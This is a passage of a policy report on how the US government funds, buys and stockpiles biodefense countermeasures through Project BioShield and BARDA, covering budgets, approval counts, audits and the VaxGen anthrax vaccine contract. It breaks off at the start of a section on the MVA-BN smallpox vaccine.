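# Government funding of biodefense countermeasures before threats appear: the track record

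## How governments pay for defences against biological threats before they appear

Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs, antibodies, tests and devices meant to prevent, detect or treat harm from a health threat. Most medicines reach the market because patients, hospitals and insurers will buy them. But they won't buy a drug for smallpox, which vaccination eradicated by 1980, or a vaccine against an anthrax attack that may never come. Since 2001 governments have therefore paid companies to develop some of these products in advance, and have bought and stored the results.

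The United States runs by far the largest effort. Under Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, the government guarantees that it will buy countermeasures that have no commercial market. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), founded in 2006, pays for late-stage development and runs the BioShield purchases. The products go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and emergency supplies. BARDA and the stockpile belong to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

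### The anthrax letters and the missing market

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* lists 22 cases identified between 2 October and 20 November. Eleven people had the inhalational form of the disease and eleven had the skin form, and five of the 22 died. The patients included a mail carrier, a news anchor's assistant and the infant child of a television employee. ASPR's twentieth-anniversary fact sheet, *Project BioShield* (2024), describes the 2004 Project BioShield Act as a response to these attacks.

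Robert Kadlec, a physician who later headed ASPR, traces the early history of American medical defences against biological weapons in a policy brief, *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (2013). The work began in the Second World War alongside the offensive weapons program, because the program's researchers needed protection. It slowed after President Nixon ended the offensive program in 1969. In 1998 Congress took the first steps towards a civilian stockpile. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it passed a broader law in 2002, and spending on biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose to $1.6 billion a year. Fifty-six academic centres and public health agencies began looking for new vaccines and drugs.

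Academic centres can find candidates, but pharmaceutical companies turn them into licensed products, and those companies mostly stayed out of biodefence. Industry representatives blamed the lack of a market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). The diseases occur so rarely that a firm could see little return on the hundreds of millions of dollars a new treatment might cost. Kadlec estimates that developing a drug or vaccine takes ten years or longer and can cost a billion dollars or more. Even among the 50 largest companies, he reports, only one candidate in six gets through all three phases of human trials.

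For a biodefense product, the company also has only one customer, the government, which has a strong bargaining position once the company has spent its money. The company cannot know how many doses the government will want, what it will pay, or whether Congress will still be funding purchases a decade later. It may also face lawsuits over side effects.

### How a BioShield purchase works

President George W. Bush proposed BioShield in his 2003 State of the Union address and signed the act on 21 July 2004. Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases, so that companies would not have to depend on annual budget votes. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure roughly as follows.

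1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent poses a "material threat" to the American population, serious enough to affect national security. The biological agents with such a determination include those that cause anthrax, botulism, smallpox, plague, tularemia, and Ebola and Marburg disease, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).
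2. The Secretary of HHS assesses what exposure to the agent would do to public health, and decides whether a countermeasure is necessary.
3. Both secretaries look at which products exist. If nothing suitable is available, they may ask the President to approve a public call for one, with an estimated number of doses, an estimated price and minimum standards of safety and effectiveness.
4. The Secretary of HHS selects a particular product. It need not have a licence yet. The data must support a "reasonable conclusion" that it will qualify for one within ten years; the limit was eight years until Congress raised it in 2013. The Secretary must also weigh how much the stockpile needs, whether the manufacturer can deliver it in time, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market.
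5. HHS signs a contract for a set quantity at a set price. The company finishes development, delivers the product to the stockpile and collects its money.

By default, the government pays on delivery, and at first this rule had almost no exceptions. Since 2006, it has been able to pay up to half of a contract's value earlier. It can advance 10 percent, which the company must repay if it fails to perform, and can add 5 percent for each development milestone the company reaches. On a $400 million contract, the company would receive $20 million per milestone, and at least $200 million would still depend on delivery. HHS can also pay a lower price for unlicensed doses and make a further payment once they are licensed.

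### What the guarantee leaves to the company

A company considering whether to develop a countermeasure must weigh the chance that the product will work and the chance that anyone will buy it if it does. If the first probability is *p*, the second *q*, the revenue from a sale *R* and the cost of development *C*, the project makes commercial sense only if *p* × *q* × *R* is greater than *C*. A BioShield contract sets a minimum for *R* and brings *q* close to 1, which removes most of the market risk. It does not reduce the technical risk, represented by *p*, and in its original form it did not help with *C* either, because the company had to fund all the development before it delivered any doses.

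At Kadlec's odds of one in six, a guaranteed sale of $600 million is worth $100 million, on average, to a firm about to begin human trials. The odds are better for a product closer to licensing. A big pharmaceutical company can spread that risk over dozens of products, but many of the firms willing to work on biodefense were small and had a single candidate, so one failure could put them out of business.

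Kadlec reports that most failures also come late, when most of the money has been spent, with 43 percent in the last phase of human trials and another 23 percent after the company has applied for a licence. Investors were reluctant to fund these stages, which the industry calls the "valley of death". The government cancelled the first BioShield contract, for an anthrax vaccine from a small company called VaxGen, in December 2006.

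The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which became law in the same month, created BARDA and allowed the milestone payments. BARDA can sign development contracts with companies whose products are too immature for a BioShield purchase, and can give them technical help. Its remit is also wider than BioShield's and includes pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases as well as the agents a terrorist might use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014).

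An interagency body, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), sets the priorities. HHS established it in 2006 and Congress wrote it into law in 2019 (ASPR, 2026). It brings together NIH, BARDA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the stockpile, as well as several departments outside HHS. PHEMCE also publishes a five-year estimate of what the work should cost. The estimate reflects the agencies' professional judgement of need, and Congress can provide much less.

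The system's legal basis is not fully settled, despite its age. Core authorities under the preparedness act expired in 2023, and on 24 November 2026 two House members introduced a bill to renew them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

### Push and pull funding

Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for research as it happens, from pull funding, which promises a purchase or a prize if a product succeeds. NIH grants and BARDA development contracts are push funding, while the original BioShield contract was almost entirely pull funding.

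With push funding, the government bears the cost of failure and has to pick promising projects before anyone knows which will work. Pull funding shifts that cost to developers, because the government pays only for results. But this attracts only developers who can raise capital in the meantime, and the government has to specify in advance what it wants and how much it will pay.

American programs mix push and pull funding. Milestone payments add some push funding to a pull contract, and since 2013 the law has explicitly allowed BioShield contracts to cover development costs. For example, a BARDA solicitation for drugs against Ebola, Marburg and Sudan viruses offers BioShield money for final development, larger-scale manufacturing and studies after approval, as well as for buying the drugs.

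Prizes are a newer way to pay for these defences. In August 2026 BARDA raised the total to $150 million for a competition to develop broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that would each work against several viruses of one family. According to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026), nine teams will receive $2.5 million each for having the best concepts. These early prizes work much like grants, because the teams are to spend the money on the next round of laboratory work.

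### One drug's path to the stockpile

Tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, is a smallpox antiviral that came out of a biodefense initiative the US government launched in 2002, when doctors had no effective drug against the disease. *Tecovirimat*, a scientific overview of the drug, describes how researchers tested a series of compounds against the group of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox, and found that this one combined antiviral strength with stability and low toxicity.

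The BioShield steps followed over several years. Homeland Security issued its threat determination for smallpox in 2004. According to a BARDA presentation, the government set a requirement in 2008 for two antivirals with different mechanisms of action. In May 2011, before the FDA had approved the drug, HHS agreed to pay its developer, SIGA Technologies, $433 million for 1.7 million treatments.

SIGA also could not have run the efficacy trials in patients that approval ordinarily requires, because there are no smallpox patients and infecting volunteers would be unethical. In such cases, the FDA's Animal Rule allows approval based on efficacy in well-studied animal models, together with human data on safety and on how the body absorbs and clears the drug. *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* explains that tecovirimat took this route because efficacy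 trials in people were not possible. The animal evidence for the two smallpox antivirals now licensed came from related viruses in monkeys, mice and rabbits.

The FDA approved tecovirimat on 13 July 2018, seven years after the purchase contract. By then SIGA had delivered two million courses. The approval notice, which ACCP's *FDA Approves TPOXX (Tecovirimat) for the Treatment of Human Smallpox Disease* reproduces, states that nobody has determined how effective the drug is against smallpox in humans. The trade publication PharmTech (2018) reported that approval entitled SIGA to $41 million that BARDA had held back, provided BARDA confirmed that the approved drug matched the courses already stored.

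Stockpiled drugs expire, so the government has to keep paying to replace them. Once a product is licensed, responsibility for restocking it can pass from BioShield to the stockpile's own annual budget. ASPR lists tecovirimat capsules as partway through that transfer and estimates that replacing them will cost $277 million over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

Ebanga, an antibody treatment for Ebola, went through the same stages in a different order. NIH scientists did the research that produced it, according to NIH's *Ebanga*, and Ridgeback Biotherapeutics then developed it with BARDA's support. Ebola still infects people, so doctors could test the antibody in patients, and the FDA approved it in December 2020. BARDA's ten-year contract to develop and scale up the drug followed in August 2023, as CIDRAP's *Emergent BioSolutions awarded BARDA contract for Ebola treatment* (2024) reports. ASPR expects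 to begin moving the drug into the stockpile's budget in the 2027 fiscal year.

The BioShield act also created the emergency use authorization so that doctors could use drugs bought before approval in a crisis. It permits the use of an unapproved product, or of an approved one for a new purpose, during an emergency. The agent must be capable of causing serious or life-threatening disease, the product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. The product need only be one that "may reasonably be believed to be effective", a much lower standard than ordinary approval requires. Authorizations are not limited to products bought through BioShield. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, HHS used them for antivirals, N95 respirators and diagnostic tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 2013, a material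 threat determination has been enough to justify an authorization, even without a declared emergency.

### Stockpiles and platforms

Governments could stockpile tecovirimat only because someone had identified the threat beforehand. A stockpile of finished products can be ready on the first day of an attack, but only if the attack uses an agent already identified as a threat and the doses have not expired. It is of little use against a previously unknown virus.

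Governments can instead fund defences that work against many pathogens, including ones not yet identified, which officials call threat-agnostic. The best-known example is the vaccine platform, a reusable way of making vaccines, such as mRNA or a harmless carrier virus, in which only the part specific to the target changes. Developers can start work on a new vaccine as soon as they know the target, and they already have much of the manufacturing and safety experience they need. They still have to design, test and produce the vaccine while the disease spreads, so a platform speeds up development but doesn't provide immediate supply as a stockpile does.

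Bundibugyo virus caused an Ebola outbreak in 2026, but the licensed Ebola vaccine and treatments target a different species, Zaire. In June, ASPR (2026) described a project to build a Bundibugyo vaccine on the same carrier virus as ERVEBO, the licensed Zaire vaccine, in the hope of having candidates to evaluate before the outbreak ended.

PHEMCE's priorities have moved in this direction. Threat-agnostic products and emerging infectious diseases together make up about 65 percent of its latest five-year estimate, although this broad category includes antibiotics for resistant bacteria.

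Other governments have set up their own institutions, most of them more recent. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), launched in 2017 with money from governments and foundations, funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and is one of BARDA's partners on Bundibugyo. The European Union created its Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in 2021 to develop, buy and stockpile countermeasures for its member states. Japan created SCARDA, a centre within its medical research agency, in 2022 to fund vaccine development for future epidemics.

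### The rival strategy: restricting research

Governments can also try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or materials could also be used to cause harm. Much of the controversy concerns gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and especially the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Governments can refuse to fund such experiments, require a review before they begin, or discourage publication of the details. American law also restricts possession of certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to registered laboratories and vetted people. Restricting dangerous capabilities and developing defences compete for attention and sometimes interfere with each other, because defenders need dangerous agents too. The CDC's botulism laboratory works under the select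 agent rules. The agency also houses one of only two laboratories in the world approved to handle live smallpox virus, which it uses partly to evaluate countermeasures.

### Why success is hard to measure

Biodefense programs are hard to evaluate because they prepare for attacks that almost never happen. Evaluators can count the patients an ordinary drug program cured, but they cannot easily tell whether a vaccine that expired unused was a waste of money or sensible insurance. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that, with no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, it was difficult to determine how much safer BioShield had made the country. A legislator could also take the absence of attacks as a reason to stop funding the program.

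BioShield might have deterred some attacks. A would-be attacker who learns that the target population has a vaccine may give up, but he may equally switch to another weapon, or may never have been capable of an attack. None of these people leaves a record that an evaluator could count. Restrictions on research are hard to evaluate for the same reason, since nobody can observe the misuse that a rule prevented.

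Most of the tests have therefore come from natural outbreaks. ASPR's 2026 budget document lists bird flu in the United States, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Marburg in Ethiopia among its evidence that preparedness is worthwhile. In its article on PHEMCE, ASPR goes further and credits past investments with keeping the 2025 Ebola and Marburg outbreaks out of the United States. Most earlier outbreaks of those diseases never reached the country either, so the claim depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the spending.

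Natural outbreaks are an imperfect test of defences against attacks. An epidemic usually starts with a few patients and gives health services some time to react, whereas a release of anthrax could expose thousands of people in an afternoon. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so the closest test for it has been mpox, a related and usually milder disease. Mpox spread around the world in 2022, and the response drew down the American supply of smallpox vaccine.

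## Budgets, approval counts and audits

In 2004, Congress set aside $5.593 billion for BioShield purchases through the end of fiscal year 2013. Kadlec reported in January 2013, with nine months left, that HHS had awarded 11 contracts worth $2.686 billion to seven companies and had bought eight products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation. Five of the eight had FDA licences.

BioShield helped secure only one of those licences. In *Twenty Years of Project BioShield* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, BARDA's director Gary Disbrow says the first licence for a BioShield-supported product came in 2012. The product was raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax toxin. The other four products were licensed either before the government bought them or without the program's help.

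The Congressional Research Service reports that HHS committed $3.309 billion over the full decade: about $1.45 billion for anthrax, $1.1 billion for smallpox, $476 million for botulism and the rest for radiation and nerve agents. The licensed anthrax vaccine cost about $24 a dose, while raxibacumab cost about $4,200. Kadlec's total of more than 50 million doses therefore consists mostly of vaccines and potassium iodide, with far fewer treatments for people who are already ill.

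Despite the promise of a ten-year fund, Congress took back the other $2.291 billion, removing money in seven of the ten years. Most of it stayed in the same field. About $1.8 billion went to BARDA for advanced development, $304 million to basic research at NIH and $137 million to pandemic influenza. Congress cancelled only $25 million outright.

Since 2014 Congress has funded BioShield one year at a time. Annual funding grew from $255 million in 2014 to $850 million in 2026. A 2019 law authorised $7.1 billion over ten years, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has not appropriated the money, according to ASPR's BioShield web page. Disbrow said in 2024 that annual budgets make it very difficult to give manufacturers a ten-year view of what the government might buy.

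### What counts as an approval

ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) puts total BioShield spending at over $12 billion and the number of products supported at 39. According to ASPR, funding from BARDA as a whole had contributed to 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances by March 2026. BARDA had reported 56 at the end of 2020.

The 110 are regulatory decisions, and they cover much more than new drugs. The FDA approves drugs and licenses vaccines and antibodies. It also clears many diagnostic tests and devices, often because they closely resemble something already on sale. The total includes BARDA's work on pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as on weapons agents, and emergency funding paid for some of it. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, the agency's budget request for 2027, lists six clearances since 2024 for tests that distinguish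 influenza from other respiratory infections. These tests are useful, but hospitals would buy similar ones in an ordinary winter.

The same request lists five "new licensed" BioShield countermeasures since 2024. Two are antibiotics for resistant infections, and one is a freeze-dried version of JYNNEOS, a smallpox vaccine already in use. The other two are new uses for existing products: a burn treatment extended to children, and a wound dressing extended to skin injuries from radiation.

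Official and outside counts of BioShield's products also differ. One outside count comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* (2019).

| Who counted | When | Products supported | Bought or delivered | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadlec | January 2013 | not given | 8 | 5 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | March 2019 | not given | 27 | 6 |
| ASPR web page | undated | 29 | 23 | 25 |
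| CSIS speakers | July 2024 | 37 | 27 | 22 |
| ASPR anniversary article and fact sheet | July 2024 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| ASPR budget request | 2026 | 39 | 27 or 34 | not given |

The recent approval figures are the easiest to reconcile. ASPR's anniversary article divides the 39 products into three that were already approved when the government bought them in 2004 and 2005, 22 that were approved later, two that are "regulated under a different mechanism", and six in late development. That leaves six unexplained, some of which are probably cancelled projects. Disbrow also counted 22 products in July 2024, but they had 26 approvals between them because a drug first approved for adults may later get a second approval for children. Adding the three products that were already approved to the 22 makes 25, the number on ASPR's web page.

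The delivery figures are inconsistent. ASPR's anniversary fact sheet lists 27 products "procured for national preparedness" and 12 that manufacturers store on the government's behalf. Those add up to 39, the total number of products BioShield has funded, but six of them were still in development. The 2027 budget request gives 27 for both categories combined in its text and 34 in its performance table. In 2019, before BARDA's contract for the Ebola antibody Ebanga, the Bipartisan Policy Center had already reported 27 purchases. I suspect officials have changed what they count as a separate product, but no published source confirms this.

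The fact sheet names 26 BioShield products. Twelve are for biological threats: six for anthrax, three for smallpox, two for Ebola and one for botulism. The other 14, more than half, are for other uses. Seven treat or prevent radiation injury, five treat burns and wounds, and two are for nerve agents and opioids. Some of the 26 were not new drugs. The Congressional Research Service notes that Neupogen and Leukine, which help the body make blood cells, and the anticonvulsant midazolam already had approval for other uses when HHS bought them.

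### Cost per approved product

Dividing $12 billion by the 22 products approved after BioShield began supporting them gives roughly $545 million per product. Including the three older products lowers the average to $480 million. Kadlec estimated that an ordinary new drug or vaccine costs $1 billion or more, so BioShield looks inexpensive by comparison.

Cost per approval is a poor basis for comparison, mainly because BioShield spends most of its money on doses. In its first decade, it spent $700 million on a single anthrax vaccine that was already licensed. A larger stockpile order raises the cost per approval even though it buys more protection, while a small order for a drug that hardly anyone could use lowers it.

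The $12 billion also leaves out much of the cost of getting products to the point where BioShield could buy them. NIH and the Department of Defense paid for a lot of the early research, BARDA's separate development budget paid for later trials, and companies put in their own money. Estimates of this wider spending depend on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service counted more than $15 billion in HHS spending on biodefense research and countermeasure development between 2001 and 2014. A 2014 article, *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, gives about $79 billion for civilian biodefense over much the same period. Neither sum is a sensible basis for calculating a cost per product, since both include spending on work that wasn't aimed at any particular product.

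Failures also distort the average public cost per success, though less than one might expect. HHS signed an $879 million contract for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine but lost only about $2 million when it cancelled, because payment depended on delivery. The company and its investors bore the other losses. A low average therefore partly reflects costs that fell on private firms, which may decide not to take part next time.

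### The five-year estimate

In July 2026 PHEMCE estimated that countermeasures would need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level the President proposed for 2026, ASPR expects a shortfall of $33.5 billion, or half the total. Pandemic influenza is the most expensive single threat in the estimate, at $15.7 billion. The weapons agents that BioShield was created to counter, including anthrax, smallpox, botulism and Ebola, together account for $7.3 billion.

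The total combines what Congress enacted for 2025, mostly presidential requests for 2026, and agencies' estimates of what they would need for 2027 to 2029 if they did not have to compete for money. BARDA's part rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the $33.5 billion gap. Its line for threat-agnostic countermeasures rises from $43 million to $4.9 billion in a single year. Congress has never funded BARDA's regular programs on anything like that scale, and it is doubtful that the agency could spend the money well. The estimate is more useful as a list of what officials would buy than as a forecast.

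The baseline is also a problem because it uses the amounts the President requested for 2026, and Congress provided more. ASPR's operating plan for 2026 shows $1.05 billion for BARDA's advanced development, $850 million for BioShield, $308 million for pandemic influenza and $1 billion for the stockpile. The first three make up BARDA's part of the PHEMCE estimate and total $2.2 billion, compared with $1.8 billion in the baseline. The baseline for the stockpile is $750 million. Using the enacted amounts reduces the gap to about $31.5 billion.

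A second correction could increase the shortfall by up to $6.8 billion over the period. The NIH baseline includes about $1.7 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, starting in 2026, which ASPR describes as a professional judgement of need. If that money never arrives, the NIH figure would fall from $2.9 billion in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026.

The NIH numbers are also uncertain because the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which does most of NIH's biodefense work, has reorganised its research. It used to have three areas: HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and other infectious and immune diseases. It now has two programs, one for infectious disease and one for immunology, allergy and autoimmune disease, so biodefense no longer has its own area. ASPR built the NIH estimate from the old biodefense category and acknowledges that it now overstates the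 relevant work. NIH says it will continue to fund research on emerging infections, and the change of category does not by itself end any project, but it will make future biodefense spending harder to compare with past spending.

The administration's request for 2027 would cut BioShield to $725 million and BARDA's advanced development by about $290 million. The advanced development line falls further, from $1.05 billion to $654 million, because about $106 million in salaries would move to another budget line. Stockpile funding would stay level. Congress does not have to follow the request. For 2026, the President asked for $2.8 billion for ASPR as a whole, and Congress provided $3.7 billion.

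### Replacing what expires

Each BioShield purchase also creates a later bill, because the doses expire. For licensed products, that bill can move to the stockpile's annual budget.

ANTHIM, an antibody treatment for inhalational anthrax, made this move in the 2025 fiscal year, when the stockpile needed no money for it. ASPR puts the replacement cost at $30 million in 2026 and $112.5 million in each of the next three years, a total of $367.5 million. If the budget line stayed at $30 million, it would cover little more than a quarter of the annual cost after 2026. The other doses would expire without replacement unless the stockpile took the money from something else.

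ASPR's table follows 13 products in this way. Their combined cost rises from $142 million in 2026 to $947 million in 2029, almost as much as the stockpile's entire enacted budget for 2026. That budget also has to pay for warehouses, transport, staff and all the products that never came through BioShield. The rows of the table add up to $2.8 billion over five years, but the accompanying text gives $854 million for "transition and replenishment", with no explanation of the difference.

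Even $2.8 billion would not fill the stockpile to the levels PHEMCE considers necessary. Earlier estimates included the full cost of meeting those targets. For the latest estimate, ASPR reduced its figures for the newer anthrax vaccine, JYNNEOS and two Ebola treatments because the old figures poorly matched past budgets and manufacturing capacity.

Under the Shelf-Life Extension Program, officials test stored drugs and can extend the expiry dates of those that are still potent. The stockpile has also closed three warehouses, which freed nearly $38 million in 2025. These savings are small compared with an inventory worth $11.9 billion. Replacing all of it at $1 billion a year would take about 12 years, even if the stockpile spent money on nothing else.

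ASPR warns that products with no commercial market may disappear if the stockpile cannot add them. A manufacturer with no orders has little reason to keep trained staff or a working production line. The government would then lose what it had spent on development and the ability to make more in an emergency. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the official record, since an approval stays in BARDA's cumulative total even if no one still makes the product.

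### What GAO found

Auditors have looked most closely at manufacturing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined three factories in its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had chosen them in 2012 to produce countermeasures in an emergency. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, vaccine had arrived only after the virus had spread through the population. HHS wanted each site to be able to deliver at least 50 million doses within four months of a new influenza pandemic, and to help other companies develop countermeasures in the meantime.

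The three factories had very little work before COVID-19. HHS paid them to make small batches for other manufacturers but had no dedicated budget for more regular work, and outside companies were hard to attract. An internal HHS review concluded that this lack of work had kept the sites from learning to produce reliably at large scale. One factory left the program in 2018. When the pandemic began, HHS reserved capacity at the other two. One of these, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, stopped production for about three months in 2021 after cross-contamination between two vaccines.

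HHS ended the program and designed a successor, BioMaP, which offers companies more flexible contracts. GAO found that the new program had no lasting source of funds and that, in April 2022, HHS had only half the contracting staff it needed. GAO recommended that HHS assess such risks systematically while designing the program, and HHS agreed. BioMaP is now running, but Disbrow said in 2024 that without continued investment the country could slip back to where it had been in December 2019.

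GAO's distinction between capacity (buildings and equipment) and capability (people who can use them to make a safe product at scale) also applies to other official measures. ASPR reports that American manufacturers met its 2025 target of 660 million doses of pandemic influenza antigen, the active part of the vaccine, within six months. No pandemic has required that output, so the number is an estimate of capacity, which the Baltimore factory also had even though it lacked capability. Likewise, the stockpile's 99.98 percent inventory accuracy is good evidence that officials know what is in the warehouses, but it doesn't measure whether a city could hand out the drugs in time.

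### Which threats the products cover

Counting products by threat is more informative than counting the total. Homeland Security's list of material threats includes ten biological ones. The products on ASPR's 2024 fact sheet address four of them: anthrax, smallpox, botulism and Ebola. None is specifically for plague, tularemia, glanders, melioidosis, typhus or Marburg disease. This matters less for the first five, which are bacterial diseases that doctors can treat with antibiotics that were already on the market. Marburg still had no licensed vaccine or treatment in 2026. Six products for anthrax give doctors alternatives if one fails, but the sixth adds less protection than a first product for Marburg would.

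The role of government money also differs by product. Neupogen existed before BioShield and had other buyers, so the program contributed a stored supply and evidence for using the drug after radiation exposure. The case that public money made the difference is strong for smallpox antivirals and anthrax antitoxins, which had almost no other customers. It is hard to see who else would have paid to finish them.

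## Contract histories: why some projects delivered and others failed

By June 2007 HHS had signed ten BioShield contracts. That month, the Congressional Research Service reported that companies had completed only the contracts for products that needed no further development, such as potassium iodide and the anthrax vaccine already on the market. None of the five contracts for products still in development had led to a delivery, and HHS had already cancelled one of them, for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine. The other four eventually supplied the stockpile with two anthrax antitoxins, a botulism antitoxin and a smallpox vaccine, all of which the FDA approved.

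### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

At the time, the licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and a booster every year. NIAID wanted a vaccine that would need at most three doses. In 2002 and 2003 it gave two companies, VaxGen and Avecia, contracts to develop vaccines based on recombinant protective antigen (rPA), a single anthrax protein made by genetic engineering. VaxGen was a small Californian firm that had never taken a vaccine through licensing.

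In November 2004 HHS gave VaxGen the first BioShield purchase contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, enough to give 25 million people three doses each. The company had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, although it was at least a year away from finishing its mid-stage human trials. GAO, which interviewed both sides in 2007, reported that one HHS official put the chance of success at 80 to 90 percent, while VaxGen put it at 10 to 15 percent.

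GAO blamed the contract's failure on the timing of the award, the risks VaxGen accepted, and the agencies' failure to settle their requirements. HHS officials had no objective way to judge whether a product was mature enough to buy, and they cited the urgency of the period to explain the timing. NIAID officials thought the purchase was premature. After HHS signed the contract, NIAID cancelled several milestones in its development contracts with VaxGen, which cut short work the company needed to finish before it could deliver anything.

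VaxGen knew the terms were bad. With a 15 percent chance of success, an $877.5 million contract is worth about $132 million on average, before manufacturing costs. The company never had more than 120 employees, and it lacked experts in keeping a vaccine stable in storage. It asked HHS for the advance that the law allowed, at most about $88 million, but HHS refused. VaxGen officials told GAO that they had counted on HHS to be flexible about the schedule. NIAID officials said they had offered to pay for outside experts and VaxGen had declined, but VaxGen said NIAID had refused to fund the work that an expert panel recommended.

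The requirements changed after VaxGen signed its contract. In June 2005 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing emergency use of an unlicensed product. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield vaccine would need to be about 30 percent of the way to a licence, and it interpreted the guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. VaxGen and the FDA did not discuss the new standard until December. HHS had bought BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use the new vaccine only after the BioThrax had run out.

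HHS extended VaxGen's deadline by two years in May 2006. In November the FDA blocked VaxGen's next trial because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would stay stable. VaxGen missed its milestone for starting the trial, and HHS terminated the contract in December.

### Whether a cheap failure is still a failure

HHS paid VaxGen $1.5 million, according to Kadlec. Representative James Langevin said at an April 2007 hearing that the company had invested $175 million of its own money (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Can BioShield Effectively Procure Medical Countermeasures That Safeguard the Nation?*, 2009). Judged only as a purchase, the contract did what its designers intended. When VaxGen failed, its investors lost their money, and HHS still had about $876 million to spend on something else.

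The $1.5 million excludes both what NIAID had paid for development and the lost time. Two years after the award, the government had no new anthrax vaccine and no second purchase contract under way. It then ordered another 18.75 million doses of BioThrax for $400 million, Defense Daily reported. Cyfendus, the newer anthrax vaccine that the government now buys, is BioThrax with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

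HHS learned from the contract only that one understaffed company could not solve a stability problem on an unrealistic schedule. It did not learn whether another company could have. Finding out quickly that rPA vaccines could not work would have been well worth a small payment, but the contract did not establish that. It is fair to call the contract a failure because BioShield existed to obtain countermeasures, though it wasted little of BioShield's money.

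HHS became more cautious afterwards, and some companies thought it went too far. In March 2007 it cancelled a competition for a drug against radiation sickness without choosing a winner. Richard Hollis, whose company Hollis-Eden had committed $85 million to a candidate, told the House hearing that HHS now wanted products close to full approval, whereas the law required only a reasonable expectation of a licence within eight years. He said HHS had created the "valley of death" by refusing to commit early, and he suspended work on the drug. Hollis had an obvious interest in the decision, and HHS apparently judged that no proposal met its minimum requirements. Even so, a government that relies on purchase contracts alone must either buy early and leave the technical risk to the company, or buy late and leave someone else to pay for development until then. BARDA's development contracts were meant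 to fill that gap in funding.

### The odds of a single award

HHS also bought from only one company, although Avecia was working on the same kind of vaccine. If *n* candidates each have a probability *p* of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Kadlec's odds of one in six, that chance is 17 percent with one award, 52 percent with four, and just over 90 percent with 13.

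The number of candidates a government needs to fund depends heavily on each one's odds of success. At the same hearing, Representative Michael McCaul said that only 8 percent of products entering trials reach the market. At that rate, the government would need 28 candidates for a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds. It would need only four late-stage candidates if each had a 50 percent chance. This is the best argument for paying for development first and signing large purchase contracts later, since a government can afford many small early investments but few purchases of $800 million.

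By 2013, BARDA and its predecessor had supported a portfolio of 80 candidates for $1.6 billion, or about $20 million each, and had ended 19 of the contracts because companies missed milestones or products failed in trials. The portfolio included seven anthrax vaccines, three smallpox vaccines and one botulism antitoxin. If each candidate had a one-in-six chance of success, the chances of at least one success in those groups would be 72, 42 and 17 percent. The botulism antitoxin succeeded anyway. The one-in-six rate is an average for large companies' products and can be badly wrong for a particular product.

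Real candidates are not independent either. VaxGen and Avecia used the same anthrax protein, so a flaw in that approach could have made both vaccines fail. Products for one disease often rely on the same animal tests, and all depend on the same regulator and budget. The FDA's 2005 guidance would have affected any unlicensed anthrax vaccine.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that a shared problem stops every candidate, while each candidate's overall odds remain one in six. Thirteen candidates would then have a 76 percent chance of producing a success instead of 91 percent, and no number of candidates could raise it above 80 percent. A fourteenth similar vaccine would then be worth less than a first candidate that works in a different way.

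### How MVA-BN reached the stockpile

After 2001, the United States acquired enough traditional smallpox vaccine for 300 million people. The vaccine was effective but unusually dangerous. By Kadlec's figures, one or two of every million people vaccinated died, and 15 to 50 had life-threatening complications. The risks were greatest for people with eczema or weak immune systems, so HHS wanted a safer alternative for them.

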